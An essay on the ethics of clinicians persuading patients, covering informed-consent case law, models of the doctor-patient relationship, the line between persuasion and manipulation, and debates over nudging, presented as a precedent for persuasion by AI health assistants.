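# Clinicians' persuasion of patients as a precedent for persuasion by AI health assistants

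## Consent, shared decisions and the kinds of influence a clinician can have

Doctors, nurses, therapists and other clinicians spend part of most working days trying to persuade patients to take a tablet, give up cigarettes or come back for a scan. Medical ethics has a long literature on when they may do this and how far they may go. Many people now also get health advice from conversational AI systems, and some ethicists look to clinical practice for rules on when such a system may persuade people for their own good.

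In an ordinary case, a 74-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can let blood pool in the heart and form clots. A clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. Her doctor recommends an anticoagulant, or blood thinner, which makes clots less likely. She refuses because her brother bled badly from the stomach on such a drug and she does not want to go through the same thing. The drug does raise her risk of a serious bleed, but at her age and with her high blood pressure, her risk of a stroke without it is greater. She is neither confused nor depressed, but her doctor thinks she is making a mistake.

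### From permission to informed consent

For most of the history of medicine, doctors would hardly have seen this as a puzzle. According to the Hippocratic writings, which the UK Supreme Court referred to in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), physicians should reveal nothing about a patient's present or future condition, because many patients had taken a turn for the worse on hearing it. Where doctors did seek consent, it meant only getting the patient's permission before starting, according to the LSU Law Center's *Defining Consent*.

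The classic statement of the permission rule comes from the Court of Appeals of New York's *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital* (1914). Mary Schloendorff entered the hospital in January 1908 with a stomach disorder. By her account, she agreed to an examination under ether but said there must be no operation. The surgeons removed a tumour while she was unconscious. Gangrene followed, and she lost some of her fingers. The court held that every competent adult may decide "what shall be done with his own body", and that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault, except in an emergency where the patient is unconscious. She still lost her case because the court found the hospital not liable for its physicians' actions. The permission rule requires a doctor to ask and obey the answer, but not to explain anything. The doctor in the atrial fibrillation case could comply by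 offering the tablet and accepting a refusal without discussing it.

The phrase "informed consent" first appeared in 1957, and serious discussion of it began only around 1972, according to encyclopedia.com's *History of Informed Consent*. In *Canterbury v Spence*, decided in 1972, a federal appeals court in Washington considered the case of a surgeon who had not told a 19-year-old that his back operation carried a risk of paralysis of about one per cent. Most American courts at the time asked what doctors in the area customarily told their patients. The Washington court instead held that a doctor must disclose a risk when a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant in deciding on the treatment. The doctor must also explain the alternatives and the likely results of having no treatment. The court allowed doctors to withhold this information in emergencies,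 or where disclosure would itself harm the patient, but not merely because they fear that a patient who hears the risks will refuse treatment she needs. So the woman's doctor has to discuss bleeding, even though it frightens her, as well as stroke.

In *Truman v Thomas* (1980), the California Supreme Court considered whether a doctor should have told a patient the risks of going without a recommended cervical smear. She had not had the test and died of cervical cancer. *Informed Consent*, a chapter in physician Bernard Lo's standard ethics guide for clinicians (2009), concludes from the case that when a patient declines, the physician needs to explain the adverse consequences. The chapter also addresses the worry that frank talk about risk leads patients to refuse treatment. In one study of 104 refusals of hospital treatment, the researchers attributed none to disclosure, while 14 patients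 refused because they had been told too little. The study is old, small and limited to inpatients, but its findings run counter to this worry.

British law changed later. Until 2015 it officially judged a doctor's disclosures by the *Bolam* test, which asked whether a responsible body of medical opinion would have supported them. Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, gave birth in 1999. Diabetic mothers face a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders will stick during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician knew this but did not tell her, and later testified that most women who heard of the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. Complications during the delivery left the baby with serious disabilities. In Montgomery's case, the UK Supreme Court dropped *Bolam* for disclosure and required doctors to take reasonable care that the patient knows of any material risk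 in the recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternative. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would care about it, or if the doctor knows or ought to know that this particular patient would. Percentages alone do not decide whether a risk is material, so a doctor who has heard about the brother must discuss bleeding with this patient even if the chance of it is small.

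In the same judgment, the judges called for a dialogue in words the patient can follow, and thought that neither a barrage of technical information nor a signature on a form would do. They relied on guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, under which a doctor may recommend an option but "must not put pressure on the patient to accept their advice". They added that the obstetrician should have explained why she thought one treatment medically preferable, after making sure that her patient knew the considerations on each side. A doctor may thus lawfully argue with a patient, and is even expected to, but may not keep her ignorant so that she will choose well.

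The UK Supreme Court addressed the remaining question of who decides which alternatives count as reasonable in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). A cardiologist had not mentioned anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen to a 39-year-old man, because he was in no pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of inflammation around the heart. He died after a cardiac arrest four days later. The judges kept the *Bolam* test for this question and found no negligence, because responsible medical opinion supported her view. They gave the example of a doctor who can think of ten possible treatments and judges, with such support, that only four are reasonable. The doctor may leave out the other six but must discuss the risks and advantages of all four, and the option of no treatment if that is also reasonable, so that the patient can choose. In the atrial fibrillation case,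 a doctor who considers aspirin no real substitute for an anticoagulant need not mention it, but she must mention a second anticoagulant that she regards as reasonable, even if she prefers the first.

### Shared decisions and four models of the doctor's role

A doctor can do all of this without giving the patient much help in deciding. *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), by the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp with Nancy King, criticises the habit of treating consent as simply giving patients information. The US Supreme Court had once defined it that way, and so had the doctors who answered a national survey. The book argues that this definition assumes medical authority and treats the patient as a passive recipient. Figures that Lo reports lend this criticism some support. Of a group of cancer patients who had just consented to treatment, 60% understood what it was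 and what it was for, 55% could name a complication and 27% could name an alternative.

Shared decision-making is the usual remedy. The clinician brings the medical evidence, the patient brings her values and goals, and they decide together. Writers disagree about how much further the clinician should go. In Lo's account, the physician also corrects misunderstandings, makes a recommendation and tries to persuade the patient to accept it. Others limit the doctor to supplying facts and leave all the values to the patient. Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel, in *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992), objected that this makes the doctor a technician, whatever it is called. Their four models are now a common way to describe the doctor's role. The models are deliberate simplifications, and each implies a different response to the woman who will not take the blood thinner.

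Under the *paternalistic* model, the doctor acts as the patient's guardian. The doctor assumes they share objective standards of what is best, gives her selected information that will encourage her to agree, and trusts that she will be grateful later. If she refused, the doctor would talk at length about strokes, say little about bleeding, and perhaps tell her that she starts treatment on Monday. The Emanuels defend this model only in emergencies, when taking the time to ask could cause irreversible harm.

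The *informative* doctor is a technical expert who gives all the relevant facts and then carries out the patient's choice. The model assumes that patients already have clear, settled values and lack only information. This doctor would check that the woman understands the odds and then record her refusal. Under this model, the doctor should not even make a recommendation, because doing so might impose the doctor's will on the patient.

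An *interpretive* doctor assumes that people often do not know quite what they want, or want things that conflict, and so acts more like a counsellor. In talking to the woman, the doctor might learn that she cares most about staying in her own home, point out that a disabling stroke threatens this more than a bleed that a hospital can treat, and ask whether that sounds right to her. The doctor helps her apply her values without judging them.

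On the *deliberative* model, the doctor does pass judgement, as a friend or teacher would. The doctor discusses which health-related values deserve more weight, says what the patient should do and tries to persuade her. That could mean telling the woman that she is giving too much weight to her brother's bad luck. The doctor uses only moral persuasion, and the decision stays with the patient.

How much the models differ depends on why she refuses. If she mistakenly believes that a bleed is more likely than a stroke, the informative, interpretive and deliberative doctors will all correct her, and that may be enough to change her mind. If she knows the odds but fears bleeding more than stroke, the informative doctor has nothing to correct. The interpretive doctor asks whether that fear fits with the other things she wants, and only the deliberative doctor argues against it.

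The Emanuels prefer the deliberative model, mainly because they think it supports autonomy. People can reflect on their desires and revise them, and a person who never does so is less self-governing, so a doctor who challenges a patient's priorities may be serving her autonomy. The Emanuels also point out that everyone already expects doctors to press patients to stop smoking or practise safer sex, which makes sense only if doctors may promote some values over others. They acknowledge the objections that doctors have no special knowledge of how health ranks against other goods, that a patient's treatment would depend on the values of whichever doctor she happened to see, and that most people go to a doctor for treatment, not to have their values revised. They answer with a distinction from Plato's *Laws* between the doctor who gives orders to slaves and the doctor who treats free people and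 prescribes nothing until he has persuaded them.

That distinction is sound, but it depends heavily on the doctor's self-restraint, and the Emanuels admit that a doctor following the deliberative model may at times lapse into paternalism. They also acknowledge that many physicians lack the training for such conversations and that health systems do not pay for the time. Where doctor and patient meet only once, as in a walk-in centre, they think the informative model may be the right one, since the doctor has had no chance to learn what the patient values.

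### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

The Emanuels allow a doctor to persuade but not to impose, and much everyday practice falls between the two. The usual classification of influence comes from the same 1986 book on informed consent. As *Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012) summarises it, Faden, Beauchamp and King divide influence into three kinds. *Rational persuasion* works by reason and argument. *Coercion* works by a threat of harm that the person cannot resist. *Manipulation* is any other intentional influence that alters either the choices a person has or how she sees them. It includes lying and withholding information, but also slanted presentation, flattery, appeals to fear, and offers. Bioethicists have generally held that rational persuasion is always permissible and that coercion almost never is, with exceptions such as imminent danger to the patient or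 to others.

It is easy to misjudge what counts as coercion at the bedside. Telling a patient "Without this drug you could well have a stroke" may frighten her badly, but it is a warning because, as Lo explains, the doctor does not propose to cause the stroke. A grim prognosis is not coercive either, even if it leaves the patient no option worth having. Threatening to discharge a patient from hospital unless she accepts the recommended care is coercive, because the doctor would be causing the harm.

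Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, a philosopher who works on medical decisions, accepts the two ends of the scheme but objects to the middle category, manipulation. On this definition, a professor who offers extra credit for attending a lecture is manipulating the students, and so is a husband who compliments his wife after a bad day, though people don't normally use the word that way. A more serious problem is that a category this broad cannot support a moral verdict. Blumenthal-Barby therefore renames most of it *non-argumentative influence*, meaning influence that works other than by reasons, and divides it into two kinds. *Reason-bypassing* influence goes around a person's reasoning and often around her awareness, as with framing (choosing one of several accurate ways to state the same fact), defaults (the option that takes effect if the person does nothing) and subconscious cues. *Reason-countering*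 influence works against a person's reasoning by stirring up feelings, playing on desires or applying social pressure, and the person often notices it. Blumenthal-Barby treats omission, the leaving out of information or options, as a separate category.

Five things that the doctor might do about the refused blood thinner fall out like this on the two schemes:

| What the doctor does | Faden, Beauchamp and King | Blumenthal-Barby |
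|---|---|---|
| Explains the odds of stroke and of bleeding, with and without the drug, and gives reasons for recommending it | Rational persuasion | Reason and argument |
| Tells her how many patients on the drug never have a serious bleed, and not how many do, so that she will accept it | Manipulation | Non-argumentative, reason-bypassing |
| Shows her a distressing video of a stroke patient to scare her into agreeing | Manipulation | Non-argumentative, reason-countering |
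| Keeps quiet about a reasonable alternative so that she will take the preferred drug | Manipulation | Omission |
| Threatens to stop treating her, when she has no other doctor to go to | Coercion | Force or severe threats |

The old scheme classes the reassuring statistic, the video and the silence together as manipulation. But the obstetrician in *Montgomery* only stayed silent, and silence is the one the judges ruled out. The statistic is true, and most doctors would be surprised to hear it called manipulation. Classification also depends on intention. A doctor who doesn't mention aspirin because it would not work is exercising the judgement that *McCulloch* protects. If she left it out to steer the patient, she would be doing something different, even though the patient would hear the same words.

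The newer categories also overlap, as Blumenthal-Barby accepts. Paying people to lose weight gives them a reason and also excites a desire. A social norm can influence people without their noticing, as when they hear that 86% of the population wear seat belts, or it can pressure them openly, as when the boss announces a day for wearing "I got my flu shot" stickers. Emotion can also support reason. The woman's refusal already rests partly on fear, and a video that makes stroke as vivid to her as her brother's bleed could give her a truer picture of her risks. Partly for such reasons, Blumenthal-Barby judges whether an act is permissible by its effect on the patient's autonomy and by what the patient can expect from her doctor, rather than by its category.

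An AI health assistant is a conversational AI system that gives people advice about their own health, whether a general chatbot or a product built for health care. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. A patient who has just turned down a blood thinner can ask an assistant about that decision on the way home.

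## The view that clinicians may give reasons and nothing more

When the woman who turned down the blood thinner discusses it again with her doctor or an AI health assistant, her adviser has to decide how far to go in trying to change her mind. One common view is that the adviser may give her information, a recommendation and arguments, but nothing more. On this view, using a selective statistic or a distressing video would be wrong even if it got her to take a drug that is good for her.

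### Informing, recommending and persuading

In *Should We Sometimes Try to Change a Patient's Mind* (2025), Lauris Kaldjian, a physician and ethicist at the University of Iowa, distinguishes five degrees of influence: inform, recommend, persuade, manipulate and coerce. Kaldjian accepts informing and recommending, accepts persuading at times, and rejects manipulation and coercion. To inform is to give the patient knowledge, and to recommend is to suggest a course of action as advisable. Persuasion comes only after both, when the clinician uses reasoning to try to change the patient's thinking and bring her decision closer to what the clinician believes is good for her health.

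The woman's doctor informs her by going through the odds of a stroke and of a serious bleed, and makes a recommendation by saying "I think you should take it." If she says no, and the doctor then asks what happened to her brother, explains how her case differs from his and describes how they would watch for bleeding, the doctor is trying to persuade her. A recommendation is complete once the patient has understood it, whatever she decides, but persuasion aims to change what she thinks, so it has to address her reasons for refusing. It also presupposes a disagreement. This is common when a patient wants to leave hospital against medical advice, as patients do in about 1–2% of American hospital stays.

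Kaldjian sets conditions for trying to influence a patient respectfully. The clinician must give reasons that bear on a goal of the patient's care, try to understand the patient's circumstances and point of view, explain the reason for pressing the matter, and acknowledge that the patient is free to disagree and refuse. These conditions make the attempt to influence open, so the patient can resist it.

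A clinician can argue at length and still not meet this standard. Anniken Fleisje's *Paternalistic persuasion* (2023) examines filmed consultations at a Norwegian hospital and distinguishes *convincing* a patient, who comes to want the treatment, from *persuading* one, who agrees to it while still preferring something else. In one film, a woman with bowel cancer rejected a drug that could cause numbness because a previous doctor had told her that it could leave people incapacitated. Her new doctor explained that a gradual start could prevent severe numbness and that the other drug's side effect, diarrhoea, could become very serious. She switched to the drug she had rejected and said she felt this was best. In another film, a man due for a kidney stone operation dreaded the needle of a spinal block and wanted a general anaesthetic. His doctor listened, argued for the block several times and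 finally said it was worth trying. The man agreed hesitantly, apparently still wanting to be asleep.

Fleisje regards the second conversation as paternalistic because the doctor would not let the man's preference decide the matter. What Kaldjian calls "persuasion" is close to what Fleisje calls "convincing", and the two accounts are compatible. Both imply that clinicians should not aim for reluctant agreement.

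### The argument from autonomy

Much of the case for stopping at argument comes from a debate about governments. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended libertarian paternalism, the view that one may steer people towards what is good for them so long as they stay free to choose otherwise. Their tool is the nudge, a change in how someone presents options that predictably shifts choice without removing any option or changing its cost much. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch replied in a 2010 essay, *To Nudge or Not to Nudge*, which Jason Collins (2018), in *Do nudges diminish autonomy*, quotes at length. Put in terms of a patient, their argument goes like this:

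1. A competent patient has the right to decide about her own treatment.
2. Respecting that right takes more than leaving her options open, which is a matter of freedom. It also means leaving her in control of how she evaluates the options and reaches a decision, which is what Hausman and Welch mean by autonomy.
3. Reasons leave her that control. She can check an argument, weigh it against what she cares about and reject it.
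4. An influence that works through inertia, inattention or the fear of loss does not wait for her judgement. Her choice then partly reflects the tactics of whoever arranged it.
5. A good result does not give the control back, so the clinician has a moral reason to keep to argument even where something else would work better.

Hausman and Welch illustrate the fourth step with pensions. An employer who sets up a voluntary pension plan helps staff by adding an option. An employer who designs the plan around staff's poor decisions about saving, so that they contribute more, may also help them, but partly by pushing them. For the fifth step, they imagine a government that flashes "Brush your teeth!" on television too briefly for viewers to notice. This takes away no options and improves everyone's teeth, but Hausman and Welch think it may threaten liberty more than punishing drivers who don't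 wear seat belts. A driver who buckles up to avoid a fine has at least made a choice and knows why. Some clinicians feel the same unease about their own methods. In *Critical Care Physicians’ Perspectives on Nudging in Communication*, one doctor said of nudges that are too strong, "We risk making the patient's decision for them."

The argument supports a presumption against influencing people by means other than reasons, but not a ban. Hausman and Welch accept some clearly paternalistic laws, such as seat belt laws. They accept that shaping a choice must be permissible when it is unavoidable, and they see little wrong with devices such as cooling-off periods, which counteract bad decisions without favouring either option. But they hold that deliberate shaping imposes one person's will on another, even if the choice would have been just as distorted without it.

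They were writing about governments, and their argument fits some medical decisions better than others. In *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare*, Jonathan Gingerich (2015) points out that non-rational processes affect all human reasoning, so their presence alone cannot make a nudge wrong. Gingerich thinks the better question is whether a nudge keeps people from engaging directly with the reasons and values in a decision they ought to make for themselves. If Gingerich is right, it hardly matters that a clinic's software lists a generic drug above an equivalent branded one, but it matters much more if someone arranges the choice between a risk of stroke and a risk of bleeding so that the patient never really weighs them.

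Hausman (2022) has since defended some mild nudges in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*. He argues that a cafeteria may display fruit more prominently than chocolate mousse, because fruit is healthier for most people and anyone who wants the mousse can still take it. Policymakers cannot know what is best for each diner, so they must rely on rules of thumb. A doctor can ask the individual patient, which makes this defence much weaker at the bedside.

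### Whether doctors should recommend at all

Some people think that even a recommendation goes too far. The bioethicist Robert Veatch argued that every clinical decision involves a judgement about what is best for the patient, and that clinicians are almost never able to make that judgement. According to The New Republic's *Autonomy Amuck*, he thinks a patient's good depends on her whole system of beliefs and values, on which a physician cannot be an authority. If he is right, the woman's doctor should tell her the odds but not what she ought to do, as the Emanuels' informative doctor does.

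Clinical genetics has such an ideal, called non-directiveness. *Attitudes Towards Non-directiveness Among Medical Geneticists in Germany and Switzerland* reports that some specialists described their job as presenting the data as neutrally as they could and leaving the decision entirely to the family. Several found this difficult because they had their own opinions, and many writers doubt that neutral presentation is possible at all.

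Most ethicists disagree with Veatch here. Fleisje reports wide agreement that recommending is not paternalistic unless the doctor does it manipulatively. Advice is a large part of what patients come for, and they can turn it down. The philosopher Julian Savulescu wrote that a doctor should be an "argument-provider" as well as a provider of facts. Daniel Groll (2011), in *What Health Care Providers Know*, agrees with Veatch that values enter into every treatment decision but denies that this leaves clinicians ignorant of what is best. Often the patient and the clinician want the same thing and disagree only about how to get it. If the woman's chief aim is to go on living in her own home, which course makes that likelier is a medical question, and a doctor who declines to answer it is withholding the expertise she needs. Veatch's point is stronger when the patient and the clinician want different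 things, because the doctor then has no special expertise. In those cases, an honest recommendation has to make clear which values it rests on.

### What medical students think

Muckler, Thomas and colleagues, including Kaldjian, tested how far future doctors accept this position in *Medical Students’ Attitudes and Experiences Regarding Persuasion of Patients by Physicians* (2025). In 2024 they emailed a survey to 525 students at the University of Iowa's medical school, and 237 completed it. The survey defined persuasion as Kaldjian does.

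Nearly all the students agreed that physicians should inform patients (97.5%) and make recommendations (95.8%), but only 55.7% agreed that a physician should generally try to persuade a patient who does not accept a recommendation. Support for persuasion depended on the stakes. It was thought ethically appropriate by 48.9% when a patient declined advice to take up walking, 47.7% when he declined a statin despite a very high risk of heart disease, and 64.1% when he wanted to leave hospital in the middle of treatment for a heart attack.

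When asked about the principles, 70.0% of respondents agreed that persuasion is appropriate because it does good and prevents harm, and 16.9% agreed that it is inappropriate because it disrespects autonomy. Respondents who did not agree with a statement did not necessarily disagree with it, since the researchers grouped "not sure" with disagreement.

To see what predicted these attitudes, they combined six answers into a score with a maximum of 30 and ran a regression that drops weak predictors. Believing that persuasion does good raised the score by about 4.1 points, and believing that it disrespects autonomy lowered it by about 2.8. This is not very surprising, because both beliefs are close to being attitudes to persuasion themselves. Men scored about one point higher than women. Scores were slightly higher among those who had seen a good role model or had willingly taken part in persuading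 a patient, and slightly lower among those who had seen persuasion misused. Year of training made no significant difference.

The students' support is hard to generalise because they all come from one school, which teaches its first-years the ethical case for sometimes persuading patients, and because more than half of those invited did not reply. Their experience on the wards may be more revealing. Of the students, 81.0% had watched a physician persuade a patient respectfully and openly, and 44.7% had watched one try to influence a patient's decision without making that clear.

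### When the argument comes from an authority

A doctor's reasons are rarely the only thing that influences a patient. The bowel cancer patient who changed her mind also told her doctor, "You are the one, of course, with the competence and experience". Another of the filmed doctors advised a pregnant woman to have a caesarean and added that if she *really* wanted a vaginal birth she would not be doing anything *very* wrong. The stress on those two words was part of the persuasion. Patients also give in because they want to please the doctor or avoid a confrontation, and frightened patients are probably more likely to do so. George Tsai, a philosopher whom Fleisje discusses, argues that even offering someone good reasons can be paternalistic if it comes from distrust, conveys that she cannot weigh reasons for herself and takes away her chance to do so.

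Hausman and Welch anticipated this problem. In the passages Collins quotes, they concede that a soft smile or an aura of authority may persuade someone when the argument alone would have failed. But they insist that "a huge difference in aim and attitude" remains between offering facts and valid arguments and exploiting someone's inattention.

This seems right as a judgement on the doctor's conduct, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Their own argument was based on the patient's control over her decision, and a patient who gives way to a doctor's authority has lost some of that control, whatever the doctor intended.

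A better reply is that deferring to a doctor can be reasonable. A patient who trusts a competent doctor about the odds has a reason for her belief, and Fleisje thinks requiring patients to make every medical reason their own would set the bar too high. Deferring to the doctor on how much a bleed matters compared with a stroke is different, and so is agreeing out of politeness or fear. Clinicians can help prevent both. *Self-determination theory in health care and its relations to motivational interviewing* includes a model speech in which a clinician advises a smoker to stop, admits that stopping is very hard and that tobacco can help at times, and says that the choice is wholly the patient's. The woman's doctor could also ask her to explain in her own words why she had changed her mind, and continue the discussion if she can say only that the doctor told her to.

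Fear does not always stop patients from responding to argument, either. The bowel cancer patient's fear of numbness may well have eased because her doctor gave her better information. In an interview with the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck, Kaldjian described respectful persuasion as a way to help an unhappy patient look past immediate frustrations to the longer-term consequences of leaving hospital.

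### When a false belief survives the argument

Groll's main example is Horace Johnson, a forty-year-old man with diabetes and gangrene in his little toe. His doctor concludes that he could die unless the toe is amputated. He refuses, and a psychiatrist finds him eccentric but not mentally ill. In one version of the case, Mr Johnson would rather die with ten toes than live with nine. The doctor can argue with him, but no study could prove him wrong, because they disagree about what matters in life. In another version, he wants to live and believes that the toe will heal on its own. The evidence and the physiology support the doctor, but she may still fail to convince him.

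This second version is the hard one for anyone who would limit the doctor to argument. Mr Johnson wants to live and may die, yet on their view the doctor is not allowed to use a method that could save him. Hausman gives a reason to think that false beliefs are special. In *Hamlet*, Queen Gertrude drinks wine without knowing that it is poisoned. She wanted wine, not poison, so her choice was a mistake by her own standards, and we can tell this without guessing at hidden wishes. Hausman thinks governments can be justified in persuading, or even coercing, people who refuse COVID-19 vaccination because of false beliefs.

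One reply is that most other methods would not change the false belief. If the doctor frightens Mr Johnson into signing the consent form while he still thinks the toe would have healed, he is in the same position as the man who gave in to the spinal block. If a photograph of untreated gangrene changes his belief by showing him what the disease does, it has worked as evidence, and the view can allow it. Another reply is that doctors make mistakes. If they were allowed to bypass a patient's reasoning when a belief is false, they would in practice be allowed to do so whenever they *think* it is false. The bowel cancer patient got her exaggerated fear of numbness from a doctor. Argument at least gives the patient a chance to notice such errors.

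Under this view, clinicians can still do more than repeat their reasons. Kaldjian notes that clinicians set a higher threshold for decision-making capacity when a patient refuses a treatment whose benefits clearly outweigh its risks, so a belief that no evidence can shift may justify reassessing whether Mr Johnson is able to decide. The British Medical Association, in guidance that Kaldjian cites, tells doctors whose patients refuse hospital admission to check for pressure and misunderstanding, and adds that people sometimes change their minds when they get better information, support and encouragement. *Choosing how to decide*, a paper on end-of-life care, defends nudges that the clinician discloses and uses only to help the patient reason well. This is close to the exception that Hausman and Welch make for cooling-off periods.

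If Mr Johnson is competent and still refuses after all this, the same guidance requires his doctors to respect the refusal, however irrational his reasons. He will keep the toe and probably die of the infection. Those who would limit clinicians to giving reasons have to accept this outcome, even if a nudge would have changed his mind.

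## The view that clinicians should use the psychology of choice for the patient's good

*Beneficent Persuasion* (2010), an essay for family doctors by J. S. Swindell, Amy McGuire and Scott Halpern, argues that doctors should learn how people actually choose and use that knowledge to steer patients towards the option that best serves the patients' own goals. Leaving patients to make their own bad decisions, they write, "merely pays lip service to the promotion of autonomy". A doctor who argues with Mr Johnson, fails to convince him and lets him die of an infected toe has respected his right to decide, but Swindell, McGuire and Halpern would ask whether she has done enough to help him.

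Swindell and colleagues start from the widely accepted premise that a patient knows her own values best, but they deny that she will reliably choose what promotes them. Behavioural economists have found that people reverse their preferences when the wording changes, misjudge how they will feel later and drift into doing nothing. A patient can therefore know what she wants from life and still choose a treatment that works against it. On this view, a doctor who counteracts the error is often supporting her autonomy.

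### Eight biases and five techniques

The essay describes eight biases that lead patients astray:

| Bias | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Vivid, rare or recent events count for too much | A mother refuses to vaccinate her child after one news report about a vaccinated child who developed autism |
| Feeling vulnerable | Someone's sense of danger doesn't match her own estimate of it | A smoker puts her odds of lung cancer high, but does not feel at risk and keeps smoking |
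| Focusing effect | Short-term trouble outweighs long-term goals | A patient who wants to live as long as possible skips bowel screening because it is inconvenient |
| Gambler's fallacy | Unrelated past events seem to change the odds | After a year of illnesses, a woman thinks she is due for a break and skips her mammogram |
| Impact bias | People mispredict how they will feel | A man delays a colostomy because he expects misery, though former patients report a quality of life as good as before |
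| Omission bias | Harm from acting seems worse than equal or greater harm from doing nothing | A woman with atrial fibrillation refuses warfarin for fear of bleeding into the brain, though a clot is the greater danger |
| Escalation | People keep to the path they are on | A patient goes on smoking because he has smoked for so long |
| Sunk cost | Past spending justifies carrying on | A patient keeps taking a useless arthritis drug because she has bought a large supply |

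The woman in the earlier example who refused a blood thinner could fit two rows of this table. Her brother's bleed is vivid to her, and she may mind a bleed the tablet causes more than a stroke it would have prevented.

Swindell and colleagues recommend five techniques to counter these biases. The first is vivid depiction, such as showing a smoker patients on ventilators, or playing waiting-room videos of children who suffered because nobody vaccinated them. The second is making screening the default by booking it automatically. The third is asking patients to imagine the regret they would feel, for themselves and for their children, if they kept smoking and got lung cancer. The fourth is framing, which includes describing the harms of self-neglect rather than the benefits of self-care, listing benefits both before and after side effects, and switching between relative and absolute risk depending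 on what the patient ought to choose. The fifth is refocusing, such as drawing a newly disabled patient's attention to how well he has adapted to past difficulties.

Most of these techniques counter the original bias with another influence rather than removing it. The essay's word for this is "rebias". The mother who saw the news report about autism now also remembers a video of a sick child, and the doctor hopes the video will offset the effect of the report.

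### When a doctor may use them

Swindell and colleagues argue that whether a doctor may persuade a patient depends on how clear it is which option serves the patient. When one option clearly does, the doctor should persuade. They expect few objections to persuading patients to take medication for high blood pressure and high cholesterol. They also describe a pregnant 30-year-old doctor who, after much research, decides against amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the fetus, because of its risks. She changes her mind after seeing a baby with a chromosomal abnormality in a waiting room. Her clinician may point out all the healthy children in the same room who were born without the test. This is the essay's most convincing case because the woman had worked out what she wanted before the bias affected her, so the clinician can compare her new choice with her earlier one and need not guess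 at her goals.

When the evidence does not show one option to be better for the patient (equipoise), the doctor may not push in either direction. The same applies when the decision depends on weighing different values, as with ending a pregnancy. In both cases, she may only tell the patient about the bias. One dialysis patient, who has just lost a leg and been left by a partner, wants to stop dialysis, believing that life will never be bearable again. Doctors should explain that people tend to overestimate how long and how badly a misfortune will hurt, then leave the choice to the patient. Although the patient will die without dialysis, high stakes alone do not justify persuasion.

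Many other decisions involve trade-offs, and for these the doctor must first learn the patient's goals. For example, a woman with advanced high blood pressure in the arteries of her lungs prefers new tablets to a continuous infusion that would give her a better chance of survival, because she does not want a permanent catheter. Once the doctor knows her goals, he should tell her that her dislike of the catheter may be working against them. He can also negotiate, for instance by suggesting a trial period. If she still refuses and he thinks this is bad for her, the essay allows that "some clinicians may choose" to show her the likely consequences starkly, perhaps in pictures.

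That last step weakens the rule. By then the woman has told her doctor her goals and heard about the bias, and the best remaining explanation may be that she hates the idea of a catheter more than he would. Swindell and colleagues accept that some patients truly prefer to avoid it even at a greater risk of death. They also say that clear-cut cases may be rare, so the step matters a good deal. The blood thinner raises the same problem. If the woman wants above all to stay in her own home and the drug makes that more likely, then under the rule her doctor should persuade her to take it. If she dreads a bleed more than a stroke, she is making a trade-off. Her refusal is omission bias only in the first case, and a doctor who has just read the table may be too quick to see the bias.

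Swindell and colleagues set limits on these methods. Doctors must not use them to serve their own financial, religious or personal interests, and the patient decides what counts as her good, which may include her appearance or her savings as well as a long life. Doctors should also watch for the same biases in themselves. This relies on trust, but Swindell and colleagues think it is the same trust that patients always place in a doctor's fiduciary duty to put their interests first. The comparison is not quite fair, because a patient can't get a second opinion on wording she never noticed.

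### Influence that nobody can avoid

Defenders of these methods often reply that doctors influence patients whatever they do. A surgeon describing two operations for breast cancer, one removing the lump and the other the whole breast, has to mention one first, and the order may affect the patient's choice. Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, similarly argue that some paternalism by institutions "cannot be avoided", because people's preferences are often unformed and defaults, wording and starting points will affect their choices anyway. Brooks (2013), in *Should We Nudge Informed Consent?*, concludes that doctors should stop asking whether to nudge and ask how best to do it.

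Applied to the surgeon, the argument runs as follows:

1. She has to choose some wording and some order.
2. Wording and order affect what patients choose.
3. So she cannot avoid influencing her patient.
4. Nobody does wrong by doing what she cannot avoid.
5. So she may choose the wording and order that will lead the patient to the best treatment.

The first four steps are sound, or close to it. The fifth does not follow, because the fourth excuses the surgeon only for having *some* effect on the patient, while the fifth lets her choose her words *for* their effect. She could instead give the chances of survival and death together, tell the patient that the order means nothing, or go through the operations again in reverse. The philosopher Scott Gelfand similarly argues in *The Meta‐Nudge* (2016) that many supposedly unavoidable nudges are avoidable. The five-step argument also does not justify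 stronger techniques, such as showing a smoker people on ventilators or asking him to imagine his children's grief, because doctors do not have to use them.

A contributor to the online magazine Cato Unbound adds that calling nudging inevitable is itself a form of framing. People tend to accept a question as it is put to them, so inviting them to discuss how to nudge makes them forget to ask whether they should nudge at all.

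The argument does show that a surgeon who knows patients lean towards whatever they hear first can't become neutral by ignoring this. If she has time to present the options in only one order, she does nothing wrong by starting with the operation she recommends, and she would be foolish to start with the worse one to look impartial.

Blumenthal-Barby, who wrote the 2010 essay under the name Swindell, later gave a reason for distinguishing deliberate steering from the influence of circumstance. Two patients agree to surgery without knowing its risks, one because the procedure is new and nobody knows them, the other because his doctor hid them to get his consent. They are equally ignorant, but the second patient's doctor has imposed his will on him. The philosophers Sarah Buss and Harry Frankfurt think that the source of an influence makes no difference to autonomy, since upbringing and chance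 shape everyone. Blumenthal-Barby is ambivalent about whether the source matters in general, but observes that people are more likely to disown a decision if they discover that someone else steered it.

### Removing a bias or adding one

Much of the disagreement is about what "correcting" a bias means. Shaw and Elger (2013), in *Evidence-Based Persuasion*, distinguish three ways a doctor can try to change a patient's mind. They consider removing the patient's biases always mandatory. Recommending a course of action and supporting it with evidence and reasons is usually permissible but sometimes inappropriate. Creating new biases is normally impermissible because it could become manipulation, though they accept it in rare cases.

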